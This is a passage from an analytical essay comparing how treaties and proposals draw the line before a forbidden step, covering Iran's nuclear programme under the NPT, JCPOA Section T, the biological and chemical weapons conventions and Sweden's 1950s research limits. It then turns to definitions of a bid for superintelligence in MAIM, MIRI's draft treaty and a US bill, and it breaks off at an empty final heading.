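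The strikes also ended most of the monitoring. According to Tabnak's text, the IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day.

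UN sanctions also returned in 2025. Under the 2015 nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure, if a party complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old sanctions would come back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not use their own vetoes to protect it. The United States had tried to use the procedure in 2020, but most Council members argued that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. Like the earlier sanctions, snapback required no finding about Article II.

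### Judging the threat in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) compares President Donald Trump's explanation for the attack with those of other officials. On 4 March, Trump told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The day before, Grossi said that the IAEA had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb".

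Gabbard's evidence to the Senate on 18 March did not support the president either. Her written statement described Iran's enrichment programme as "obliterated" by the 2025 strikes and said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. She left this passage out when she spoke, and told senators that she had been short of time. In the vaguer version she delivered, she said that before the war Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure" and was refusing inspectors access to key facilities (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She also told the senators that Iran "maintained intention" to restore its enrichment programme (Al-Monitor, 2026).

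These statements are hard to reconcile completely, but a country can intend to rebuild something without having started. Neither comes close to supporting Trump's claim of a bomb in two weeks. The best support for that claim is the uranium Iran had already enriched. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts this at about 972 pounds (440 kilograms) enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. But Iran would still have had to make a working weapon from it, which American officials had earlier estimated would take several months to about a year.

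Senator Jon Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had judged Iran to be an imminent nuclear threat. She answered that "the only person who can determine" this was the president. Ossoff replied that assessing threats was exactly her responsibility, according to ABC News (2026). CIA director John Ratcliffe did call Iran an "immediate threat", but the actions he listed included building up missiles during the negotiations, which is different from building a nuclear weapon.

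Gabbard was right that the president decides what the United States does about a threat. But how close Iran was to a bomb is a question of fact, and intelligence agencies exist to answer such questions. If only the president may answer it, no evidence from his own government can count against his reason for going to war.

### The second referral and the bills to leave the treaty

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end the fighting. Grossi said an Iranian pledge not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). He could not provide it at the time because Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and would not report on the material there, though it occasionally let them into its power reactor at Bushehr.

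The Board found Iran non-compliant over this refusal the same month. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, twenty years after the first referral (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said that damage from the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto any new measure.

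Iran's mission in Vienna went further and called the Board's findings "ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal powers, in a message quoted in Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Board's Flawed Resolutions*. That objection is weak because the Statute expressly gives the Board the task of finding non-compliance. Iran has a stronger argument about safety. Iran says that information from inspections could help its enemies, who have bombed the same facilities before, choose targets. That is a reason to negotiate how inspectors handle information, but it doesn't explain why Iran hasn't given the IAEA even written reports about what happened to its uranium.

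By 13 November, according to Tabnak, the IAEA could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The site points out that this does not prove diversion. The Board had also complained of an absence of confidence in 2005, because of Iran's own concealment. The uncertainty in 2026 arose partly because the strikes had driven the inspectors out and partly because Iran refused to let them back in. It could help to justify another attack. In late November Trump was inclined to strike after the New Year if there was no deal, according to a Fox News report cited in Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026).

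Members of Iran's parliament have registered ten proposals to withdraw from the NPT, and one member, Mahmoud Nabavian, also wants Iran to change its nuclear doctrine, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Lawmakers sent a bill to the parliament's Presiding Board in September, as reported in Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The government has been more careful. In October a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran would keep to its obligations as long as it remained a party, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Iran was still a party at the start of December, but the head of parliament's national security commission, Ebrahim Azizi, had said on 23 November that parliament would pass the withdrawal law quickly once the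 state's leadership had decided, as quoted in TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

Article X of the NPT lets a state leave on three months' notice if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Withdrawal would not excuse any earlier breach by Iran, but Article II would no longer apply to its later work, whether or not that work counted as manufacture.

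### The case for leaving the line vague

Foster gave the original reason for not defining manufacture. In a statement that the Congressional Research Service reprints, he said that one could imagine "many hypothetical situations" and doubted that any general definition "unrelated to specific fact situations" could cover them all. Iran's detonators support his view, because they gained other uses after AMAD ended.

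A precise rule is also easier to work around. If a treaty forbids only parts that have no use outside a bomb, a government can look for another use for each part, or stop work one step short of what is forbidden. When the line is uncertain, a cautious government may stay further away from it.

Discretion can also help diplomacy. In 2009 the Board learned that Iran had been building an enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, without telling the IAEA. The Board described Iran's silence as "inconsistent with" its safeguards arrangements but made no formal finding of non-compliance. In 2012 and 2020 it again criticised Iran without such a finding. Formally accusing Iran each time might have left less room for negotiation, and the delay in 2003 at least gave the European agreement a chance.

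But these cases all concern safeguards, where the rules are much more detailed than Article II. The Board knew roughly what Iran had been obliged to do and chose how strongly to respond. It could have the same choice under a clear definition of manufacture. A government that values flexibility needs discretion over the response, but it doesn't necessarily need a vague rule. The better arguments for vagueness are that nobody can foresee every case and that states would exploit gaps in a list of what counts as manufacture.

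### The case that vagueness invites pretext

Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, has called the prevention of an Iranian bomb a "false pretext" for both wars. The danger he describes exists even if one rejects his account of Iran's programme. If no rule specifies the forbidden act, a government that wants to attack can cite whatever is available, such as highly enriched uranium, a few scientists' research or an intention to rebuild. It can also change its reason later without admitting that the first was wrong.

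The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) defends the strikes, arguing that they happened because Iran had amassed far more uranium than it could plausibly need for civilian use and refused to account for it. The size and enrichment of the stockpile were good reasons for alarm. But inspectors had been verifying the stockpile until the attacks of June 2025, so Iran's refusal to account for it can't explain those attacks, though it may explain the second war.

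Vagueness also gives the accused state less reason to hold back. If other governments may treat enrichment, research or intention alone as an attempt to get a bomb, stopping short of a bomb doesn't protect a country from attack, and some of its politicians will conclude that only a bomb would. The calls in Iran's parliament for a new nuclear doctrine are consistent with this, although they came during a war and the government's official opposition to nuclear weapons had not changed.

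But Iran benefited from the same vagueness for years. It built up a stockpile for which the U.S. State Department saw no credible peaceful purpose, and no international body could rule that this broke Article II. A stricter, clearer rule might have deterred Iran or brought on the confrontation sooner.

A definition would probably have made little difference in March 2026, when the dispute was mainly about facts. Trump claimed that Iran would soon have a finished weapon, which would be alarming under any reading of the treaty. The IAEA and American intelligence had both given assessments that undercut his claim, and he was free to disregard them. A breach of the NPT also doesn't give other countries a right to attack. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack has begun usually require that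 the attack be imminent, which is one reason the word "imminent" mattered so much in the Senate.

A definition might have mattered more in June 2025, when Israel and the United States could have been describing similar work in different terms. If the NPT's parties had agreed that manufacture included making a prototype or a part with no other use, but not calculations alone, other governments could at least have asked Israel which of these it was alleging. The parties could have kept Foster's purpose test for cases they had not foreseen. But someone would still have had to examine the evidence, and the IAEA's mandate is largely limited to nuclear material. Even where the IAEA's authority is clear, as it was over the bombed sites, its Board can only refer a case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

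## Which other rules draw the line before "manufacture"?

Governments have written several rules for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that apply at an earlier stage of weapons development than Article II does. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran banned specific warhead-related activities. Two regional treaties ban research on nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons permit or forbid the same substance depending on its purpose and quantity. In 1958 Sweden set a limit for its scientists, who found it hard to apply.

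### A list of named activities

Iran concluded the 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of its limits concern uranium and centrifuges, but Section T concerns warhead work. In the text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), Iran promised to avoid four kinds of activity that "could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device":

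- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- designing, making, acquiring or using multi-point explosive detonation systems "suitable for" such a device;
- doing the same with certain high-speed and X-ray cameras, which engineers use to record what happens during an explosion;
- doing the same with explosively driven neutron sources, or special materials for them.

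The bans on modelling and neutron sources had no exceptions. Iran could work with the detonation systems and cameras if the Joint Commission, made up of the seven governments and the European Union, approved them for a non-nuclear purpose and the work was open to monitoring. Section T had no expiry date, while many of the limits on enrichment lasted 10 or 15 years.

All four items match subjects in the IAEA's investigation of AMAD. Under Section T, nobody has to decide whether a computer model counts as "manufacture", because modelling a nuclear device is itself a breach. For the dual-use items, the section also shifts the burden of proof. Under Foster's purpose test, other governments must show that Iran wanted a detonation system for a bomb. Under Section T, Iran must state another purpose in advance and persuade the Joint Commission. If Section T had applied earlier, Iran could not have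 waited until 2015 to say that its multipoint technology had a conventional purpose.

A list can also omit relevant work. Section T doesn't mention detonators on their own, preparations for a nuclear test or fitting a warhead to a missile, although the IAEA had investigated all three.

### The dispute over verifying Section T

In September 2017 Amano told Reuters that other sections of the deal committed Iran to submit declarations, accept safeguards or give inspectors access, but that he could find no such commitment in Section T. He also said Russia thought verifying the section was outside the IAEA's mandate (VietNamNet, *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*). Two days after the interview appeared, Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, replied that the parties "must have a common understanding of its terms" (Iran Watch, *Ambassador Haley on IAEA Inspections*,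 2017). In August, Albright and Heinonen (2017) had complained in *Iran's Military Sites and the Nuclear Deal* that the IAEA had made at best a general statement about its monitoring of Section T. They considered access to military sites essential.

Blanc (2017) replied in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that the IAEA had the authority it needed. The Security Council and the IAEA's Board had asked it to verify Iran's nuclear commitments under the deal, and its August 2017 report listed Section T among the commitments it was monitoring. Blanc reported that the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol. For the rest, it could use the deal's procedure for access to undeclared sites, set out in Section Q.

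Under Section Q, the IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access. Iran could propose another way to resolve the concern, but if the two sides had not agreed within 14 days of the request, the dispute went to the Joint Commission. Five of its eight members could then decide within a week what was necessary, and Iran had three more days to do it. The process could take 24 days from the request for access, whereas the IAEA had waited more than three and a half years at Parchin.

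Under the voting rule, Russia, China and Iran could not block access together, because the United States, the three European governments and the EU had five votes, a majority. The Europeans lost that majority when the United States left the deal in 2018.

Blanc has the stronger argument about authority, but Section Q helps only after the IAEA has grounds for suspicion. Satellite photographs can reveal a building for explosive tests but not computer modelling. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Likely Violations of Section T* alleges that Iran probably broke the modelling ban after the deal took effect in 2016. It also says that modelling is easy to disguise with cover stories, which makes its own allegation hard to check. The Congressional Research Service found that until July 2019 the IAEA, the EU and every participating government except the United States had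 indicated that Iran was keeping its commitments. Their statements are good evidence about centrifuges, which inspectors could count, but weak evidence about modelling.

Amano wanted clearer definitions of the technology in Section T. *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson 2017) reports that he also suggested that Iran declare its relevant technology to give inspectors a baseline. Blanc doubted the value of both ideas and expected any declaration by Iran to be incomplete and misleading. But inspectors can learn from a false declaration, as they did from Iran's first list of explosives accidents.

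His objection to detailed technical definitions is stronger. He warned that if the parties banned only cameras above an exact speed, they might in effect license Iran to use cameras just below it. He preferred to let the IAEA investigate each case in context. That would make evasion harder but leave Iran less sure of what it could lawfully buy.

### Banning research and development

A treaty can also draw the line earlier by prohibiting activities that come before manufacture. The African and Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties, signed in 1996 and 2006, do this most fully. Their parties promise not to "conduct research on, develop, manufacture" or otherwise acquire a nuclear explosive device. Both treaties count an unassembled device as a device, so a state could not comply by storing the parts of a bomb separately. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states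 voted to adopt in 2017, bans developing nuclear weapons but does not mention research.

The zone treaties clearly cover design work that Article II arguably misses. Modelling a warhead is research on one, and a government couldn't defend it under those treaties by saying the work was only "feasibility and scientific studies". That defence might succeed under the 2017 treaty, which doesn't define "develop". The word ordinarily suggests work towards making something, and a government could say it only wanted to know whether a bomb was possible.

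But the extra verbs do not settle the status of dual-use work. Testing a fast detonator is research on a bomb only if the detonator is for a bomb. The word "research" may also cover too much. Both zone treaties protect peaceful nuclear activities, but neither specifies whether a government may study how nuclear weapons work to protect its population from them.

The parties expanded the prohibition much more than they expanded verification. Both zone treaties rely mainly on IAEA safeguards, which concern nuclear material. The Central Asian treaty also requires an Additional Protocol, and the African treaty allows a complaint from one party to lead to a special inspection. These measures could reveal a laboratory, but they would probably miss a few physicists with a computer unless one of them talked or published.

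Iran could cite these treaties to argue that governments mention research when they want to ban it, so Article II of the NPT, which doesn't mention it, must permit it. The argument has some force, since the drafters of the later treaties knew the wording of Article II. But they may have mentioned research only to remove doubt about whether that wording already covered it, and states in Africa or Central Asia cannot settle by themselves what all the parties to the NPT agreed to.

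The Security Council's 1991 terms for Iraq prohibited even more. After the Gulf War, Resolution 687 required Iraq to agree not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons, material usable in them, "any subsystems or components", or related research, development, support and manufacturing facilities. Iraq had 15 days to declare everything in these categories and had to let inspectors remove or destroy what they found.

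The terms named components and facilities, so inspectors could treat a laboratory as forbidden without proving that anyone had begun building a bomb there. In 1992 the IAEA supervised the demolition of buildings at Al Atheer, a centre of Iraq's warhead work. The Council imposed these terms on a country that had just lost a war, and few governments would accept such terms voluntarily.

Even so, the terms didn't prevent disputes over dual-use goods. The United States claimed that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets, and no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

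### Purpose, type and quantity

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty uses this test, which specialists call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of forbidden germs because vaccine makers need dangerous germs. A vaccine institute may keep a small culture of anthrax, for example, but could not justify several tonnes.

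The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same idea. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect water, but the convention prohibits filling an artillery shell with it. The criterion also covers poisons invented after the convention was written.

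Because the criterion refers to type and quantity, investigators can compare what a country has with what its stated purpose requires, instead of relying only on guesses about intent. Under a nuclear version of the rule, Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium would by itself have been a breach in 2025 if, as the U.S. State Department judged, it had no credible peaceful purpose.

Quantity is much less useful for judging research. A laboratory can learn a great deal about a pathogen from a tiny sample, and it can describe the work as defensive. Calculations have no meaningful quantity. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

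The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and gives them lists of chemicals called schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants inspectors routinely visit. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals in the most dangerous group, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. But a chemical that is not on any schedule can still be a chemical weapon if somebody intends it as one.

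This arrangement largely answers Blanc's objection to detailed definitions. The parties to the Iran deal could have agreed on specifications for the cameras and detonation systems Iran had to declare, and stated separately that less capable equipment was still forbidden if Iran wanted it for a bomb. Inspectors would have had their definitions, and Iran could not have evaded the ban by using equipment that fell just short of the specifications.

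The table applies three of these approaches to the work the IAEA attributes to AMAD. None of the three bound Iran at the time. The last column adapts the criterion for germs and chemicals to nuclear work.

| Activity | Section T | Ban on research and development | General purpose criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detonators | Not on the list | Breach if they were for a bomb | Breach if their type or number did not fit a permitted use |
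| Multipoint initiation | Breach without prior approval, if suitable for a bomb | Breach if it was for a bomb | Breach if the design did not fit a permitted use |
| Computer modelling of a device | Breach | Breach | Breach if the criterion covers calculations |
| Explosively driven neutron sources | Breach | Breach if they were for a bomb | Probable breach, since a permitted use is hard to find |
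| Fitting a payload to a missile | Not on the list | Doubtful, since the zone treaties exclude separable delivery systems | Breach if the design was for a nuclear warhead, since the convention on germs also bans specially designed means of delivery |

### Sweden's line between protection and design

The Biological Weapons Convention permits "protective" work, which can look much like work on a weapon. Sweden had already faced this difficulty with nuclear research. Its National Defence Research Institute (FOA) began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, mainly to learn how to protect the country from them but also to find out whether Sweden could make its own. The historian Thomas Jonter gives the fullest account in *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), which draws on FOA's declassified files. He wrote it for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, which wanted to show the IAEA that the work had ended.

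In July 1958 FOA completed plans for two research programmes. The device programme was to produce 10 kilograms of plutonium by 1965 and a prototype weapon in 1966. The protection programme was to study an attacker's weapons so that Sweden could plan its tactics, tanks and fortifications. The programmes were similar in size. FOA estimated that the device programme would need 395 people and about 120 million kronor, and the protection programme 283 people and 100 million. Both programmes involved producing plutonium, but protection research did not need it to be weapons grade.

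Parliament approved the protection programme and rejected the device programme. But the government also wanted "freedom of action", which meant that Sweden could still choose to build a bomb a few years later without having lost much time. FOA therefore had to avoid design research while preparing the information for a decision on a design, which Jonter calls "an inherent contradiction".

In December 1959 a committee of the governing Social Democrats concluded that nobody could draw a clear line between protection research and design research. It recommended that the government issue guidelines and decide borderline cases itself. The next year the government refused FOA's request for 5.6 million kronor to gather basic information for designing a device. It then issued a directive that allowed FOA to study the effects of nuclear weapons and the conditions for using them in combat, but prohibited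 research aimed at producing technical and economic information for making or testing them.

FOA worked close to the line and probably crossed it. In September 1959 it asked Sweden's atomic energy company to study what producing weapons-grade plutonium would involve. The company completed detailed reports, including costs and staffing, in the spring and summer of 1960. FOA also advised the head of the army on how small a nuclear artillery shell could be. Jonter accepts that a country may need to understand weapons-grade plutonium to protect itself, but he doubts that it needs to know what making its own would cost.

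Swedes later argued about whether FOA had obeyed parliament. Christer Larsson claimed that a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers had deliberately misled the country. Olof Forssberg, who investigated for the government in 1987, found that parliament had banned only research aimed directly at design. Jonter thinks Larsson went too far, but concludes that FOA exceeded its limits at least a couple of times. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped Jonter declassify the files, disagrees with Jonter's analysis of the protection research.

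The limit gave the government a reason to refuse money for design work, but it did not stop Sweden from getting much closer to a bomb. By 1968, Sweden had a programme that could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). It signed the NPT on 19 August that year (Jonter, 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). Jonter's archival work suggests that Sweden's weapons research continued in some form until 1968, although some accounts say it ended in the early 1960s. If Jonter is right, the research was still going on when Myrdal told the Geneva conference how hard it would be to police the first rungs of the ladder.

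Enforcing a line like Sweden's requires evidence of why scientists did each piece of work. Jonter found that evidence in requests, budgets and internal memoranda that had been secret for decades. A foreign inspector in 1960 would have seen a plutonium laboratory that could serve either programme. The Swedish government could see the files, but it was a poor judge of its own compliance because it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

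### Judging the whole pattern

The "nuclear firewall" that Dalton and colleagues proposed in 2017 relies less on the explanation for any one activity. It sorts activities into green, yellow and red, and identifies eight areas of warhead research: detonators, high explosives, plutonium or uranium shells, neutron generators, tritium technology, computer codes that model compression and neutron movement together, hydrodynamic experiments, and preparing the explosive package for a missile or bomb. Work in one area doesn't prove that a country has a weapons programme, but a country active in all eight should attract far more scrutiny than a country active in one or two.

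The IAEA investigated Iran's alleged work in seven of these areas, all except tritium. Iran offered separate explanations for much of it, some of them plausible individually. Applying the firewall also means judging how likely it is that one country would have innocent reasons for so many of the steps towards a warhead, especially if the same organisation managed them.

The method would miss a small project in one area, and it works only if somebody detects several activities. It also counts political circumstances towards suspicion, including international isolation and a dangerous security environment, although Dalton and colleagues want the scheme to treat all countries alike.

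They tested the framework on historical cases and built a trial algorithm that measures how close a country is to being able to make a weapon and how well its activities fit their stated purposes. They acknowledge that the algorithm needs much more statistical work and testing. Success with past cases is also limited evidence, because analysts already know which of those countries wanted a bomb.

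Dalton and colleagues say that activities that together reflect a cohesive effort to get a nuclear weapon would be a "clear violation" of the NPT. This is essentially the purpose reading of Article II, so the violation is less clear than they suggest.

The firewall would also be hard to turn into a treaty rule. Its designers withheld some technical specifications and the pairs of activities they consider most revealing, partly because a government that knew every indicator could try to avoid them. This secrecy is reasonable for a tool that helps analysts decide where to look, but states could not be expected to obey limits they had never seen.

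## How have people defined a bid for superintelligence?

No government has agreed to a rule against building superintelligence, so no official has had to explain what a bid is, the way Foster had to explain "manufacture". The closest things to a definition are in a strategy paper about sabotage, a draft treaty, a public statement and a bill in the US Congress. The US government also uses the word officially, but with a different meaning.

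### A bid for dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The sabotage could begin covertly and escalate to cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and want governments to turn it into a stable form of deterrence.

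The phrase would be hard to use in a treaty. "Unilateral" seems to exclude a project shared by several allies, though their rivals would fear it about as much. "Dominance" is a goal, so applying the phrase would require finding out what a government wants, as the purpose reading of Article II also does.

In practice, the proposal depends more on whether rivals feel threatened than on the builder's purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect a state to disrupt a rival's project whenever it "perceives" the project as an imminent threat. That prediction is plausible, but a norm needs a standard that other governments can apply too, because otherwise any attack would be legitimate if the attacker felt threatened enough.

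In September 2025, after the first strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Just over five months later, the United States went to war with Iran. Trump and the IAEA disagreed about how close Iran had been to a bomb, and nobody had the authority to settle which of them was right.

### The dispute over the trigger

In April 2025 MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticised the proposal for lacking a usable red line. It argues that deterrence works only if a rival has to cross the line to get what it wants, and the other side can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The proposal's main term for what states should deter, "destabilizing AI projects", is not precise enough for this. Its appendix also lists some "critical capabilities", including expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks. Those abilities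 are dangerous, but a company could develop them without trying to dominate anyone.

Hendrycks had by then given the clearer example, in a social media post, of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He calls this an intelligence recursion because each generation of AI would build a better one. He expected it to take months and to be visible to rivals.

MIRI replied that this line comes very late. A country might need only a short time to get from an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software autonomously, to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Its rivals would have to notice and respond within that time. A state could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more research each month, so that no single step justified an attack. If governments moved the line earlier, to the abilities that make automated research possible,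 it would cover a lot of commercial work, because a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that.

The plan for inspections is also somewhat circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspectors. But as MIRI points out, a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspectors.

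In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI work. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might watch the chips and miss a new model design that mattered more. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had recognised that states must learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. Arnold doubts that either government would do this accurately and in time.

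Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a useful red line, and that in most projections rivals would have months or years between its start and superintelligence. They distinguish "fully autonomous" AI research from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Much of the law also depends on vague words such as "reasonable". They concede that a line can be too vague to shape anyone's expectations, and give "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as an example.

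Recursion is the best part of this answer because it is an activity we can describe without knowing anyone's motives. But the word "fully" narrows it, much as "only" narrows Foster's example about components. If a few people at a laboratory have to approve the AIs' experiments, the research is not fully autonomous, even if they never reject one.

The examples of useful vagueness are less convincing. Everyone would recognise a national blackout, even if they disagreed about what response it deserved, but a recursion could begin without any outward sign. "Reasonable" works in law largely because courts apply it and people learn from their decisions. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that talks between governments could clarify the line, and that if talks fail, a rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage against it that it had crossed one.

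### "Seek to develop" and "by any means"

MIRI's draft agreement is written as law, so its wording deserves a close reading. MIRI has published more than one version, including an annotated one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

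Under Article I of the draft, a party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence "by any means". MIRI modelled this on Article I of the NPT, but it is closer in function to Article II, which bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Article II doesn't apply to the states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, whereas the draft's ban applies to every party.

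The wording also closes some of the gaps in Article II. The only kind of attempt Article II bans is seeking help with a bomb, but under MIRI's draft a party that tries alone and fails is also in breach. The draft's term "develop" covers earlier work than Article II's "manufacture" does. Each party must "prohibit and prevent" such development within its borders, which matters because private companies do much of the leading work in AI.

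The phrase "by any means" ensures that the ban still applies if someone invents a new method, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons discovered after it was signed in 1993. But the phrase doesn't help decide when an attempt begins. For example, it's unclear whether a government that pays for a study of whether superintelligence is feasible is seeking to develop one. Myrdal's objection to policing the earliest steps applies here too.

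Whether a developer "seeks" superintelligence also depends on its aim. A company that accidentally built a superintelligence while trying to make a better programming assistant would have developed one without seeking to, so the ban on seeking would not have applied to it before it built the system.

### "Materially advance"

The draft's next sentence covers building superintelligence by accident. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, the parties also promise not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] as described in this Treaty". This clause applies to any activity that has that effect, whatever the developer intended.

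Without its last five words, the clause would be extremely broad. Faster chips, cheaper electricity for data centres and some mathematical theorems could all bring superintelligence closer. "Materially" presumably excludes trivial contributions, but since nobody knows how far away superintelligence is, nobody can say which ones are trivial.

The words "as described in this Treaty" probably limit the clause to what later articles restrict, including large training runs and some kinds of research. A government that wanted a broader ban could argue that the words describe superintelligence rather than the activities, which would leave "materially advance" open-ended. The draft's definitions support the narrower reading. They define "dangerous AI activities" as those that "substantially increase the risk" of superintelligence, and the later articles set out the term's full scope. But Article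 I doesn't use this term, and a lawyer would ask why the drafters used two phrases for what seems to be the same idea. Using the defined term in Article I would remove most of the doubt.

Under the draft, if a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties "shall" also assume that it was trying to create superintelligence. Section T of the Iran deal was similar in that Iran had to justify work with dual-use equipment in advance. Under MIRI's draft, the new international agency could likewise approve exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, by a two-thirds vote of its council.

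Counting any breach of a training limit as a bid spares inspectors from guessing at motives, but it can mislabel other violations. A hospital that trained an oversized medical model without permission would have broken an important rule, but it would not have tried to build a superintelligence. The difference matters because MIRI's draft agreement allows sanctions, and ultimately force, in response to an attempt. It would be better to treat exceeding the limit as a violation and require further evidence before calling it a bid.

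The draft's terms would be much quicker to update than the NPT's, which can change only through a slow and demanding amendment procedure. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's director-general could immediately change the training limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This addresses Foster's worry that no general definition could cover every future case, but it also means a company could break the law by doing something that was legal the day before.

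### Calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would allow development only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the statement.

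The statement is useful evidence of support for a norm, but it doesn't say where development begins. Someone could sign it whether they wanted to stop only the final training run or most AI research now. Its conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. The signatories did not name a body that would decide whether scientists agreed or the public approved.

Supporters of a ban in the US Congress have been more specific. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create such an AI, and would pause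 work above a certain amount of computing power while a new government department wrote safety rules.

People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so prosecutors would not have to show that a developer wanted a superintelligence. A recklessness test suits AI better than a test of purpose, because a developer may be unsure what its next model will be able to do. The bill had not become law when The Standard described it, and it would bind only people under American jurisdiction.

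### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

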